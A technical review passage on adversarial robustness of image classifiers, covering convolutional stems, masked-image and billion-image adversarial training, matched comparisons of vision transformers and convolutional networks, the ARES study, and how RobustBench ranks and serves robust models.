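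For small networks, the convolutional stem helps far more against attacks in norms not used in training than against the training attack. In the ℓ2 norm, it adds 12.9 points to ViT-S and 10.4 to ConvNeXt-T. At larger sizes the gain falls to 2.2 points for ViT-B and 1.5 for ConvNeXt-B after 50 epochs. In the ℓ1 norm, ViT-M and ViT-B are slightly more robust with the patch stem. The convolutional stem's large advantage in unseen norms is well established only for small networks and the medium-sized ConvNeXt.

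Singh and colleagues do not know why the stem helps, but their tests of different designs narrow the possibilities. They gave ConvNeXt-T several stems with random initial weights:

| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 4 × 4 patches | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Overlapping 7 × 7 patches | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7 × 7 convolution, then 3 × 3 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
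| 5 × 5 convolution, then 3 × 3 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 × 3 convolution, then 3 × 3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Neither overlap alone nor a second convolution after a large first filter has much effect. Robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks rises as the first filter gets smaller, but this result depends partly on the initial weights. Once Singh and colleagues had pretrained the last two designs properly, the difference between them was negligible. In InternImage, a newer network originally designed with a convolutional stem, switching to a patch stem lowered robustness by only 1.3 points in the ℓ2 norm and 1.4 in the ℓ1 norm.

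The training recipe also affects robustness in unseen norms, and not always in the same direction as ℓ∞ robustness. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues has a patch stem and scores 44.40% in ℓ∞, 45.32% in ℓ2 and 21.76% in ℓ1. With the newer recipe, the same architecture scores 4.2 points higher in ℓ∞ but 7.3 lower in ℓ2 and 6.9 lower in ℓ1. ConvNeXt-T with the new stem scores only about three points higher than the Debenedetti model in each of the unseen norms.

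Among the large models, which family is more robust depends on the attack. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points in ℓ∞, while ViT-B leads by 7.2 points in ℓ2 and 8.7 in ℓ1. Older residual networks do worse under all three norms. For example, a WideResNet-50-2 has a robust accuracy of 38.12% in ℓ∞, 22.08% in ℓ2 and 4.48% in ℓ1.

### Pretraining with masked images

The studies above used ordinary training with labels for pretraining. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead pretrain on attacked images, without labels. They build on masked image modelling, in which a network is given part of an image and trained to reconstruct the rest. This teaches an encoder how the parts of an image relate to one another but does not make it robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) reports that a ViT-B pretrained this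 way was much less robust under PGD than versions pretrained in four other ways.

*MIMIR* first adds a perturbation δ to the picture x and hides 75% of the patches at random. In a 224 × 224 picture with 196 patches, 49 stay visible. The encoder, which will later become the classifier, turns these 49 into an internal representation z. A small decoder then tries to reconstruct the original picture without the perturbation. There is no class label for the attack to target, so it looks for the δ that makes the reconstruction as bad as possible. The weights then change to reduce the loss:

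```
L = MSE( x, decoder(z) ) + λ · I( x + δ, z ),     z = encoder(x + δ)
```

The first term is the mean squared error between the original picture and the reconstruction. To keep it low, the encoder has to retain the content of the picture and discard the perturbation. The second term, weighted by λ, is the mutual information between the attacked picture and z, which measures how much information z contains about the input. An encoder that passes on less information can pass on less of the perturbation.

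The penalty also has a cost. The representation z depends on x only through x + δ, so it can't contain more information about the original than about the attacked picture:

```
I( x, z ) ≤ I( x + δ, z )
```

A strong penalty would therefore also limit what the encoder keeps about the original picture, and the reconstruction term has to counteract this. Mutual information is hard to compute exactly for pictures, so Xu and colleagues use approximate measures of dependence.

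After pretraining, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a classification layer and fine-tune the network. The encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, so each pretraining step takes much less computation than one on full images. The researchers report better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and they also adapted the method to Swin and ConvNeXt. They tested it against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, which matters because the method deliberately restricts the flow of information.

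A related approach replaces the hidden patches with noise. *Beyond Pretrained Features* proposes pretraining a network to remove strong noise from images, then using this ability to defend the classifier built on it.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

The largest robust ImageNet models before 2024 had around 200 million parameters and were mostly trained on about a million images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to train transformers with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images.

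The method divides training into a long stage that takes little compute per epoch and a short stage that takes more. By default, the first stage uses one attack step and images of 112 × 112 pixels, which a ViT with 16 × 16 patches splits into 49 patches instead of the 196 in a full-size image. The second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps. In the ImageNet experiments, the first stage lasts 200 epochs and the second lasts 20.

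Wang and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the computation in the first stage, using a ViT-B on ImageNet. Every network in the table went through the same second stage. The robust accuracies come from 20-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

| Pictures in the first stage | Computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1.0× | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Reduced to 160 pixels | 0.5× | 74.7% | 53.9% |
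| Reduced to 112 pixels | 0.25× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One block visible, 75% hidden | 0.25× | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches visible, 75% hidden | 0.25× | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cuts computation by three quarters and lowers robustness by two points. Random masking, which works well for reconstructing missing parts of an image, performs worst for classification.

Without the second stage, the network trained on 112-pixel images had 39.3% accuracy under PGD instead of 52.5%. Using two or three attack steps in the first stage changed the final robustness by no more than 0.1 points. In the second stage, three steps gave 52.5% and one step gave 50.6%. At least for this network, stronger attacks are therefore worth the extra computation only in the second stage.

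The four training sets range from the 1.28 million labelled pictures of ImageNet to DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion pictures from the web. The web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues use the text encoder of a CLIP model. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learn to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. AdvXL keeps the text encoder fixed and trains only the image encoder, on attacked pictures. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is:

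```
L = − 1/(2n) · Σi [ log( exp(Ti·Ii / τ) / Σj exp(Ti·Ij / τ) )
                  + log( exp(Ii·Ti / τ) / Σj exp(Ii·Tj / τ) ) ]
```

Here Ii and Ti are the encoded picture and caption of pair i, both scaled to length 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar pairs. The loss is low when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. If a picture shows a dog on a beach, the attack changes its pixels to move its encoding away from "a dog on a beach" and towards other captions. Training then adjusts the image encoder to move the encoding back. The text encoder can also turn class names into the weights of a classifier, which links this training to ordinary image classification.

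The largest released model is a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights. Its training on DataComp-1B and ImageNet used 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0% in the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 4/255, 70.4% in ℓ2 at ε = 2 and 46.7% in ℓ1 at ε = 75, although its training used only ℓ∞ attacks. These results exceeded the previous records by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points.

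The architecture is a plain ViT, so the new records did not need a special robust design. Model size, data and training length all increased relative to earlier models, so a comparison with those models cannot separate their effects. A smaller ViT-H/14 with the same data and schedule reached 69.8% in ℓ∞, 1.2 points less than the ViT-g/14. This suggests that the data and the long training contributed much more than the last increase in size. The *RobustBench* model list of May 2026 does not include either network.

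## Comparing network families under the same training

Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. Good experiments support both answers because they control for different things. Some compare networks without adversarial training. Others train every network with the same recipe, even when it suits one family poorly, or test only attacks under the norm used in training.

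Before vision transformers were introduced, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that architecture affected robustness more than size did. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) object in *Robust ART* that such comparisons ignored differences in training and may therefore overstate the effect of architecture.

### Ordinarily trained networks and very small budgets

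Early claims that transformers are more robust were based largely on networks without adversarial training. Shao and colleagues suggested that convolution itself made networks easier to attack. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) object in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons matched a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights against a ViT-B with about 86 million, and that the networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

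They repeated the test with two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, the transformer was more robust, with 22.1% accuracy for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. Changes this small are less than one colour step, so an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps, could not record them. At ε = 4/255, both networks' accuracy was 0.0%.

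Tang and colleagues made a much larger comparison of ordinarily trained networks. They trained 49 designs from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, with the same learning-rate schedule and light augmentation. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for convolutional networks, and AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers (which mix image patches with fully connected layers instead of attention) because SGD makes their training fail. They tested the networks with nine attacks at three budgets each (0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm). A worst-case score counted only the images that a network classified correctly under every attack at a given budget.

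The five most robust networks under AutoAttack were all transformers: two ViT-Bs, a DeiT-B and two versions of ViTAE, a transformer with built-in convolutions. Tang and colleagues concluded that, at comparable sizes, transformers resist attacks best, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks. Swin was an exception, a transformer that behaved more like a convolutional network.

This order depends heavily on the test. DeiT beat ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM. Models are also hard to compare at larger budgets because scores can fall to near zero. The worst-case score of a ViT-B with 16 × 16 patches was 22.3% at the smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the largest.

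The shared recipe did not suit all the networks equally well. This ViT-B reached a clean accuracy of only 66.7% with it, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for transformers, the same ViT-B reached 75.1%, but its worst-case score fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Part of that fall may come from how the study calculates the score. Another of its ViT-Bs has a worst-case score of 75.8% and a clean accuracy of 74.7%, so the scores apparently leave out images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Calculated over all test images, 22.3% and 18.7% would become about 14.8% and 14.0%. The study's method therefore does not lower transformers' scores for the clean accuracy they lost under the shared recipe.

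The choice of optimiser could also have affected the comparison. Switching a MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW raised its accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. For ResNet, AdamW usually lowered robustness, so SGD probably did not hold back the larger convolutional networks.

Tang and colleagues tried adversarial training on only a few of their networks. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B's from 66.6% to 60.1%, and they concluded that transformers benefit more from it. Most of the difference between these drops comes from the starting points, since the networks started 9.7 points apart and ended 2.3 points apart. Training on equal numbers of attacked and unmodified images raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. With the recipe designed for transformers, it instead fell by 0.4 points, although the training attack was far weaker (0.5/255 instead of 16/255).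 The gain under the shared recipe may have occurred because the attacked images served as augmentation that the recipe lacked.

### Two networks of equal size after adversarial training

Bai and colleagues then trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 adversarially, using a one-step attack at 4/255. They first used each network's usual recipe. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S ended with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD because heavy augmentation and attacks together had made the images too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

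Exchanging the recipes worked badly in both directions. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet recipe of SGD and light augmentation, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.9%, 8.4 points lower than with its own. ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, and heavy augmentation made its training unstable. One element of the transformer recipe did carry over to ResNet-50, the GELU activation function:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
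|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The AutoAttack results in the last two rows differ by five of the 50,000 test images. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks that use parts of the transformer recipe.

ResNet-50 with GELU and DeiT-S match in size, number of epochs, training attack and activation function, but not in optimiser, learning-rate schedule or augmentation. If they had shared those settings too, the choice of recipe would have decided the winner. ResNet-50 would win by about eight points under the ResNet recipe, and DeiT-S would win under the transformer recipe because ResNet-50 does not train reliably with it. Letting each network use settings that work for it seems more sensible, though it requires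 judging how hard to search for those settings.

The tie also holds only at this level of training. The ResNet-50 with ReLU is a weak baseline. Croce and colleagues list another standard ResNet-50 that reaches 34.96% under AutoAttack, nearly closing the gap without GELU. Singh and colleagues later raised the very similar ViT-S to about 44%, which ResNet-50 reached only after Peng and colleagues redesigned it.

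Bai and colleagues also found a case where training explained a large gap between the two families. They attacked the ordinarily trained networks with up to four textured patches, together covering at most 10% of the picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The DeiT-S recipe included CutMix, whose pasted rectangles resemble the attack. Adding CutMix alone to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment raised it to 52.4%.

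### Twenty architectures under one recipe

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. They used the same optimizer (AdamW), learning-rate schedule, augmentation and number of epochs (100) for every network. They tested the networks with AutoAttack in ℓ∞ and with PGD in three norms, using budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack.

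The table shows half of the networks. PVTv2 is a transformer that reduces its resolution in stages, and CoAtNet and CvT combine attention with convolution.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 12.4 | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| CoAtNet | 17.0 | 77.73% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 32.17% |
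| ViT | 9.8 | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG | 14.7 | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| Swin | 27.4 | 80.44% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet | 55.9 | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| DenseNet | 1.1 | 83.23% | 44.02% | 22.55% | 21.87% | 19.48% |
| PreActResNet | 23.5 | 87.96% | 45.81% | 18.60% | 16.46% | 15.11% |
| ResNet | 23.5 | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
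| CvT | 19.5 | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

Convolutional networks are the most robust to the kind of attack used in training. The four best under AutoAttack are PreActResNet (a ResNet with its layers in a different order), ResNet, WideResNet and DenseNet. DenseNet is within 0.1 points of WideResNet, with one fiftieth as many weights. The order changes under the other norms. PVTv2 is 30 points more robust than ResNet to ℓ1 attacks, and its worst-case accuracy is more than twice ResNet's. Liu, Tang and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks adapt too closely to the attack used in training. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained with TRADES.

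The networks differ greatly in size, because making them equal caused some training runs to collapse. Three pairs have roughly similar numbers of weights:

| Pair | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt / ViT | 42.66% / 38.00% | 12.18% / 29.24% |
| ResNet / ViTAE | 45.40% / 33.22% | 14.32% / 28.13% |
| DenseNet / MLP-Mixer | 44.02% / 31.81% | 19.48% / 27.42% |

The reversal appears in all three pairs, so size is unlikely to explain it. (MLP-Mixer has no attention, which makes the third pair weak evidence about transformers.)

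Not every network performed as well as it could under the common recipe. The WideResNet's 44.13% is well below the 48.45% that Peng and colleagues report for a smaller WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training. The worst-case result also depends on the attack budgets. The ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and for most of the networks the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks determine the worst case almost entirely. With smaller budgets in those norms, the ℓ∞ attack would affect the worst case more, and the convolutional networks would probably rank higher.

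Purely convolutional networks and networks with attention also overlap in the ranking. VGG, which is purely convolutional, has slightly higher worst-case accuracy than Swin, a transformer. CvT comes last, and CeiT, another transformer with convolutions, has about the same worst-case accuracy as ResNet. The range among networks with attention, from 8.76% to 33.54%, is wider than among purely convolutional ones.

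Liu, Tang and colleagues explain the advantage of PVTv2 and CoAtNet by the sparsity of their weights, meaning that most of them are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A class that fits random labels easily can memorise its training images, so good results on those images say less about new ones. For a linear classifier with two classes, adversarial training has a complexity R_adv with the upper bound:

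```
R_adv ≤ R + ε · Θ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n
```

Here R is the complexity without attacks, d is the number of colour values in an image, n is the number of training images, and Θ is the largest ℓp norm allowed for the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so the factor containing d is about 55 if the limit on the weights uses the ℓ2 norm (p = 2) and 1 if it uses the ℓ1 norm (p = 1). Limiting the ℓ1 norm also tends to push many weights to zero. Sparse weights could therefore help robustness carry over from training images to new ones.

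The trained networks partly fit this account, since PVTv2 and CoAtNet had the highest share of weights near zero. But the bound applies to linear classifiers and concerns new images under the same kind of attack, while the striking result in the table is about new kinds of attack. Under the attack used in training, the two sparse networks are less robust than ResNet.

Results on ImageNet support this finding. Singh and colleagues found that their largest ConvNeXt was more robust than their largest ViT in the ℓ∞ norm but less robust in ℓ2 and ℓ1. Those networks had a different training recipe, dataset and size, so the reversal is less likely to be an accident of one study.

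### The ARES study

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The models had ordinary training, pretraining on larger datasets, self-supervised training or adversarial training. The most robust were among the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks that the team trained adversarially itself, using three attack steps at 4/255. The team tested these networks with AutoAttack on 1,000 random validation images.

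| Approximate size | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights | 54.3% | 55.6% | – |
| 90 million weights | 56.8% | 57.3% | 49.7% |
| 200 million weights | 60.1% | 62.3% | – |

Swin is more robust than ConvNeXt at every size, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 22 images on this test set. The gap between the two transformers is much larger, with Swin-B 7.6 points more robust than ViT-B, which has about the same number of weights. This suggests that attention is not the main cause of robustness, because ConvNeXt, which has no attention, is closer to Swin than ViT is.

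The older ResNets did worse, with 34.1% for ResNet-50, 42.2% for ResNet-101 and 46.7% for ResNet-152, but they are not part of a matched comparison. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used four of the ARES networks, reports that ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD. These results therefore cannot show how much of ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet comes from its design.

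The training settings could account for much of the difference in robustness. Liu, Dong and colleagues added them to Swin-S one at a time. Label smoothing, in the fourth row of the table, sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%.

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| + RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
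| + MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| + weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

These additions raise one architecture's score by 6.9 points, three times the largest gap between Swin and ConvNeXt. MixUp alone contributes 5.2 points. Earlier recipes disagreed about heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues, who trained from random weights, did better without it, while Singh and colleagues, who started from pretrained weights, benefited from it. The initial weights cannot fully explain this disagreement, because Swin-S started from random weights and still gained from augmentation. The best weight decay also differed. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred 0.5 for XCiT, but raising it from zero to 0.1 lowered Swin-S from 55.4% to 53.7%.

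Pretraining added little to the final robustness. Swin-B reached 57.3% from random weights and 57.4% from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although the pretrained model learned faster. Starting ViT-B from the image encoder of a CLIP model lowered its robustness from 49.7% to 42.8%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured robustness at many budgets. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded, then plotted the share of images still classified correctly as ε grew. The curves for their adversarially trained architectures mostly kept the same order. An exception was an earlier ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, trained at 16/255. At 4/255 it scored 41.0%, compared with 46.7% for the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255, but at 8/255 the denoising model was more robust.

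### Which design features might matter

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute robustness to three features of modern networks rather than to attention: dividing the input into patches, larger convolution filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not vary these features separately under attack. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), Wang, Bai and colleagues used the same three features to build convolutional networks that match transformers on out-of-distribution images, such as blurred pictures or pictures in an unusual style.

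In an earlier comparison, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on a set of difficult natural photographs. Each network used its usual training recipe, but Bai and colleagues found that changing the training had little effect on such images and attributed the advantage largely to attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues, including two researchers from that study, later reached the same level without attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, likewise found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and the best transformers on shifted data.

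Results for patches on unusual images probably do not carry over to attacks. Peng and colleagues found that a stem with separate patches made a ResNet-50 less robust than one that shrinks the image later, and Singh and colleagues improved both ViT and ConvNeXt by replacing their patch stems with convolutions. Swin and ConvNeXt also reduce the resolution in stages, which ViT does not, and this is a more likely source of their robustness. Both place most of their blocks in the third stage and only a few in the last, which Liu, Dong and colleagues note fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that a small last stage helps. No experiment in the ARES study tests this feature separately, but Singh and colleagues trained an Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has convolutions but no stages, and it was only as robust as a ViT-S.

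On ten ImageNet test sets, most of them with unusual images, adversarial training lowered the average accuracy of ConvNeXt-B from 49.3% to 42.9% and of Swin-B from 46.7% to 42.0%, but raised that of ViT-B from 35.8% to 39.1%. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that attacked images act as data augmentation for ViT, which has the fewest built-in assumptions about images. ViT-B also started from a much lower accuracy, as it had in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

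### A worked example from RobustBench

The ImageNet list of Croce and colleagues contains enough versions of the same architectures to compare the effect of network family with that of all other factors. All scores below are AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255, and the table leaves out combinations of networks.

| Architecture | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.24% | 34.96% | 8.7 |
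| ViT-B | 34.40% | 54.66%, with a convolutional stem | 20.3 |
| Swin-B | 38.30% | 56.16% | 17.9 |
| Swin-L | 53.82% | 59.68% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 56.14%, with a convolutional stem | 0.3 |

The lowest-scoring ViT-B and Swin-B both come from Mo and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet for only ten epochs. The highest-scoring ViT-B comes from Singh and colleagues, and the highest-scoring Swin-B from the ARES study. The list has only two versions of ConvNeXt-B, both trained with carefully chosen recipes, so the small spread between them does not show that training hardly matters for this network. The smaller ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues scored 0.08% after training with a recipe that did not suit it.

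With such spreads, anyone can find support for either family. The best ViT-B beats the best WideResNet-50-2 by 14.1 points, which looks like a victory for transformers. The ConvNeXt-B from the ARES study beats the Swin-B of Mo and colleagues by 17.5 points, which looks like a victory for convolution. Pairs from the same research group are much closer:

| Source of both networks | First network | Second network | Gap in points |
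|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-B, 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | 0.3 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Swin-L, 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | 1.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% | ViT-B, 54.66% | 1.5 |
| Mo and colleagues | Swin-B, 38.30% | ViT-B, 34.40% | 3.9 |

The two Swin-Bs at 38.30% and 56.16% have the same architecture, so nearly all of the 17.9-point gap must come from training. For ViT-B, the stem accounts for a small part of the spread. Singh and colleagues compared otherwise similar ViT-Bs after 50 epochs and found that the stem added 2.6 points, which leaves roughly 18 points for the training recipe. A ten-point difference between two published models from different groups is therefore poor evidence about their architectures.

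The small gaps do not prove that architecture is unimportant, because ConvNeXt and Swin are unusually similar for members of opposite families. ConvNeXt's proportions come from transformers, and Swin's stages come from convolutional networks. Less similar designs can show much larger gaps under the same recipe, as Swin-B and ViT-B do in the ARES study. The comparison also covers only one norm and one budget.

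The gap between two networks can also change with the training recipe they share. ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 7.1 points in the ARES study but by only 1.5 in the work of Singh and colleagues, where both have convolutional stems. The ARES study based its recipe on Swin's ordinary training settings and tested additions to it mainly on Swin networks. These choices may have favoured Swin and the similar ConvNeXt over ViT.

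The choice of test images also matters when the differences are this small. The ARES Swin-L scores 62.3% on the study's own 1,000 images and 59.56% on the 5,000 used for the RobustBench list, and its lead over ConvNeXt-L shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.1.

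## Collections of published robust models and how to read their rankings

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so researchers who need a robust network often download one. Several public collections provide checkpoints, and one, RobustBench, also ranks them.

### Where to find robust checkpoints

In 2019, MadryLab, Aleksander Mądry's research group at MIT, released a library called *robustness*, which contains some trained networks and code for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues list three of the networks, all ResNet-50s. One CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 49.25% in the ℓ∞ norm, and the other has 69.24% in ℓ2. The ImageNet network has 29.22% in ℓ∞.

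Microsoft's collection, *robust-models-transfer*, contains the networks from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Its ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 are on RobustBench's ImageNet list. The collection also includes six networks trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3, among them a DenseNet-161 and a MobileNet-v2. Few other sources offer robust ImageNet models that are DenseNets or networks designed for phones.

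ARES, the software library behind the study by Liu, Dong and colleagues, supplies the networks they trained. RobustBench lists only four of these, the base and large versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. For an experiment with four ARES networks, Reznik and colleagues could load ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L through RobustBench but had to get ResNet-101 and ViT-B from ARES.

These omissions make residual networks look weaker on RobustBench's list than they are. Five of the seven on the list date from 2019 or 2020. ARES's ResNet-152 scored 46.7% on the study's own test images. A similar score on RobustBench would rank it second among the residual networks there, behind the redesigned WideResNet-101-2 of Peng and colleagues at 48.94%.

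RobustBench consists of a leaderboard, which is a website with scores, and a model zoo, which is a set of checkpoints that anyone can load with the same software. The original paper by Croce and colleagues describes more than 120 evaluated models and more than 80 in the zoo. By May 2026 the zoo had 162 entries just for robustness to attacks. The leaderboard is slightly longer because some researchers keep their weights private and the maintainers have not yet added some other models to the zoo.

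### The entry rules

RobustBench accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- The gradient of the network's output with respect to the image must, in general, not be zero. Otherwise gradient-based attacks make no progress.
- The network must always give the same output for the same image. Randomness makes single gradients unreliable and changes the measured accuracy from run to run.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. Some defences first search for a cleaner version of the image in many small steps. An attack would have to follow its gradient back through the whole search, which is slow and often fails.

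These conditions correspond to the three sources of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues justify the conditions by noting that these kinds of defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that defences with a mathematical guarantee are an exception, so the rules can exclude a defence that works.

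RobustBench can use AutoAttack on every model because it restricts which models may enter. Designing a separate adaptive attack for each defence would be more reliable, but it would take a lot of time and every evaluation would be different. RobustBench still accepts stronger attacks from outside, and it ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

To submit a model, researchers run the standard test, then fill in a short record that includes the robust accuracy from their own paper. That figure can differ noticeably from the test result. For example, the record for the WideResNet-34-20 from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) lists a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%.

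### The tracks and the software

A track combines a dataset with a type of change to the images. The table shows the number of entries in the May 2026 copy of the model list, excluding reference networks that were trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Change to the images | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | 16 |
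| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Common corruptions | 12 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ attacks, 4/255 | 29 |
| ImageNet | Common corruptions | 11 |

A high rank in an attack track doesn't guarantee good results on common corruptions, which are changes such as fog, blur and noise that no attacker has chosen. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three robust ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an extreme case, since adversarial training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

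Loading and testing a model takes a few lines of Python:

```
from robustbench import load_model, benchmark

name  = 'Salman2020Do_R18'
model = load_model(model_name=name, dataset='imagenet', threat_model='Linf')

clean, robust = benchmark(model, model_name=name, dataset='imagenet',
                          threat_model='Linf', eps=4/255, n_examples=5000,
                          data_dir='path/to/imagenet')
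```

The identifier combines the first author's name, the year, the first word of the title and, here, the architecture. The software downloads the checkpoint automatically, but users have to obtain the ImageNet images separately because of their licence. For this ResNet-18, the result should be close to the listed 52.92% clean and 25.32% robust accuracy.

A model's score when retested may not exactly match the published one. Croce and colleagues warn that even clean accuracy can vary slightly with the version of the supporting software. Image preparation also affects the score. Until May 2022, the ImageNet corruption test enlarged each picture to 256 pixels and cropped it back to 224, although the pictures were already the right size. Removing this step swapped first and second place in the ranking.

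### What the ImageNet ranking contains

The ImageNet list for ℓ∞ attacks has 29 robust models:

| Architecture | Models | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 8 | 59.68% |
| ConvNeXt | 7 | 58.48% |
| ResNet or WideResNet | 7 | 48.94% |
| ViT | 3 | 54.66% |
| XCiT | 3 | 47.60% |
| Mixture of ConvNeXt and Swin | 1 | 58.50% |

No DenseNet, EfficientNet or MobileNet appears, but this doesn't mean these families did badly. Researchers choose which models to submit, and ImageNet has no track for ℓ2 attacks, which Microsoft's DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2 were trained to resist. The published scores for Xie and colleagues' robust EfficientNets come from PGD, not AutoAttack.

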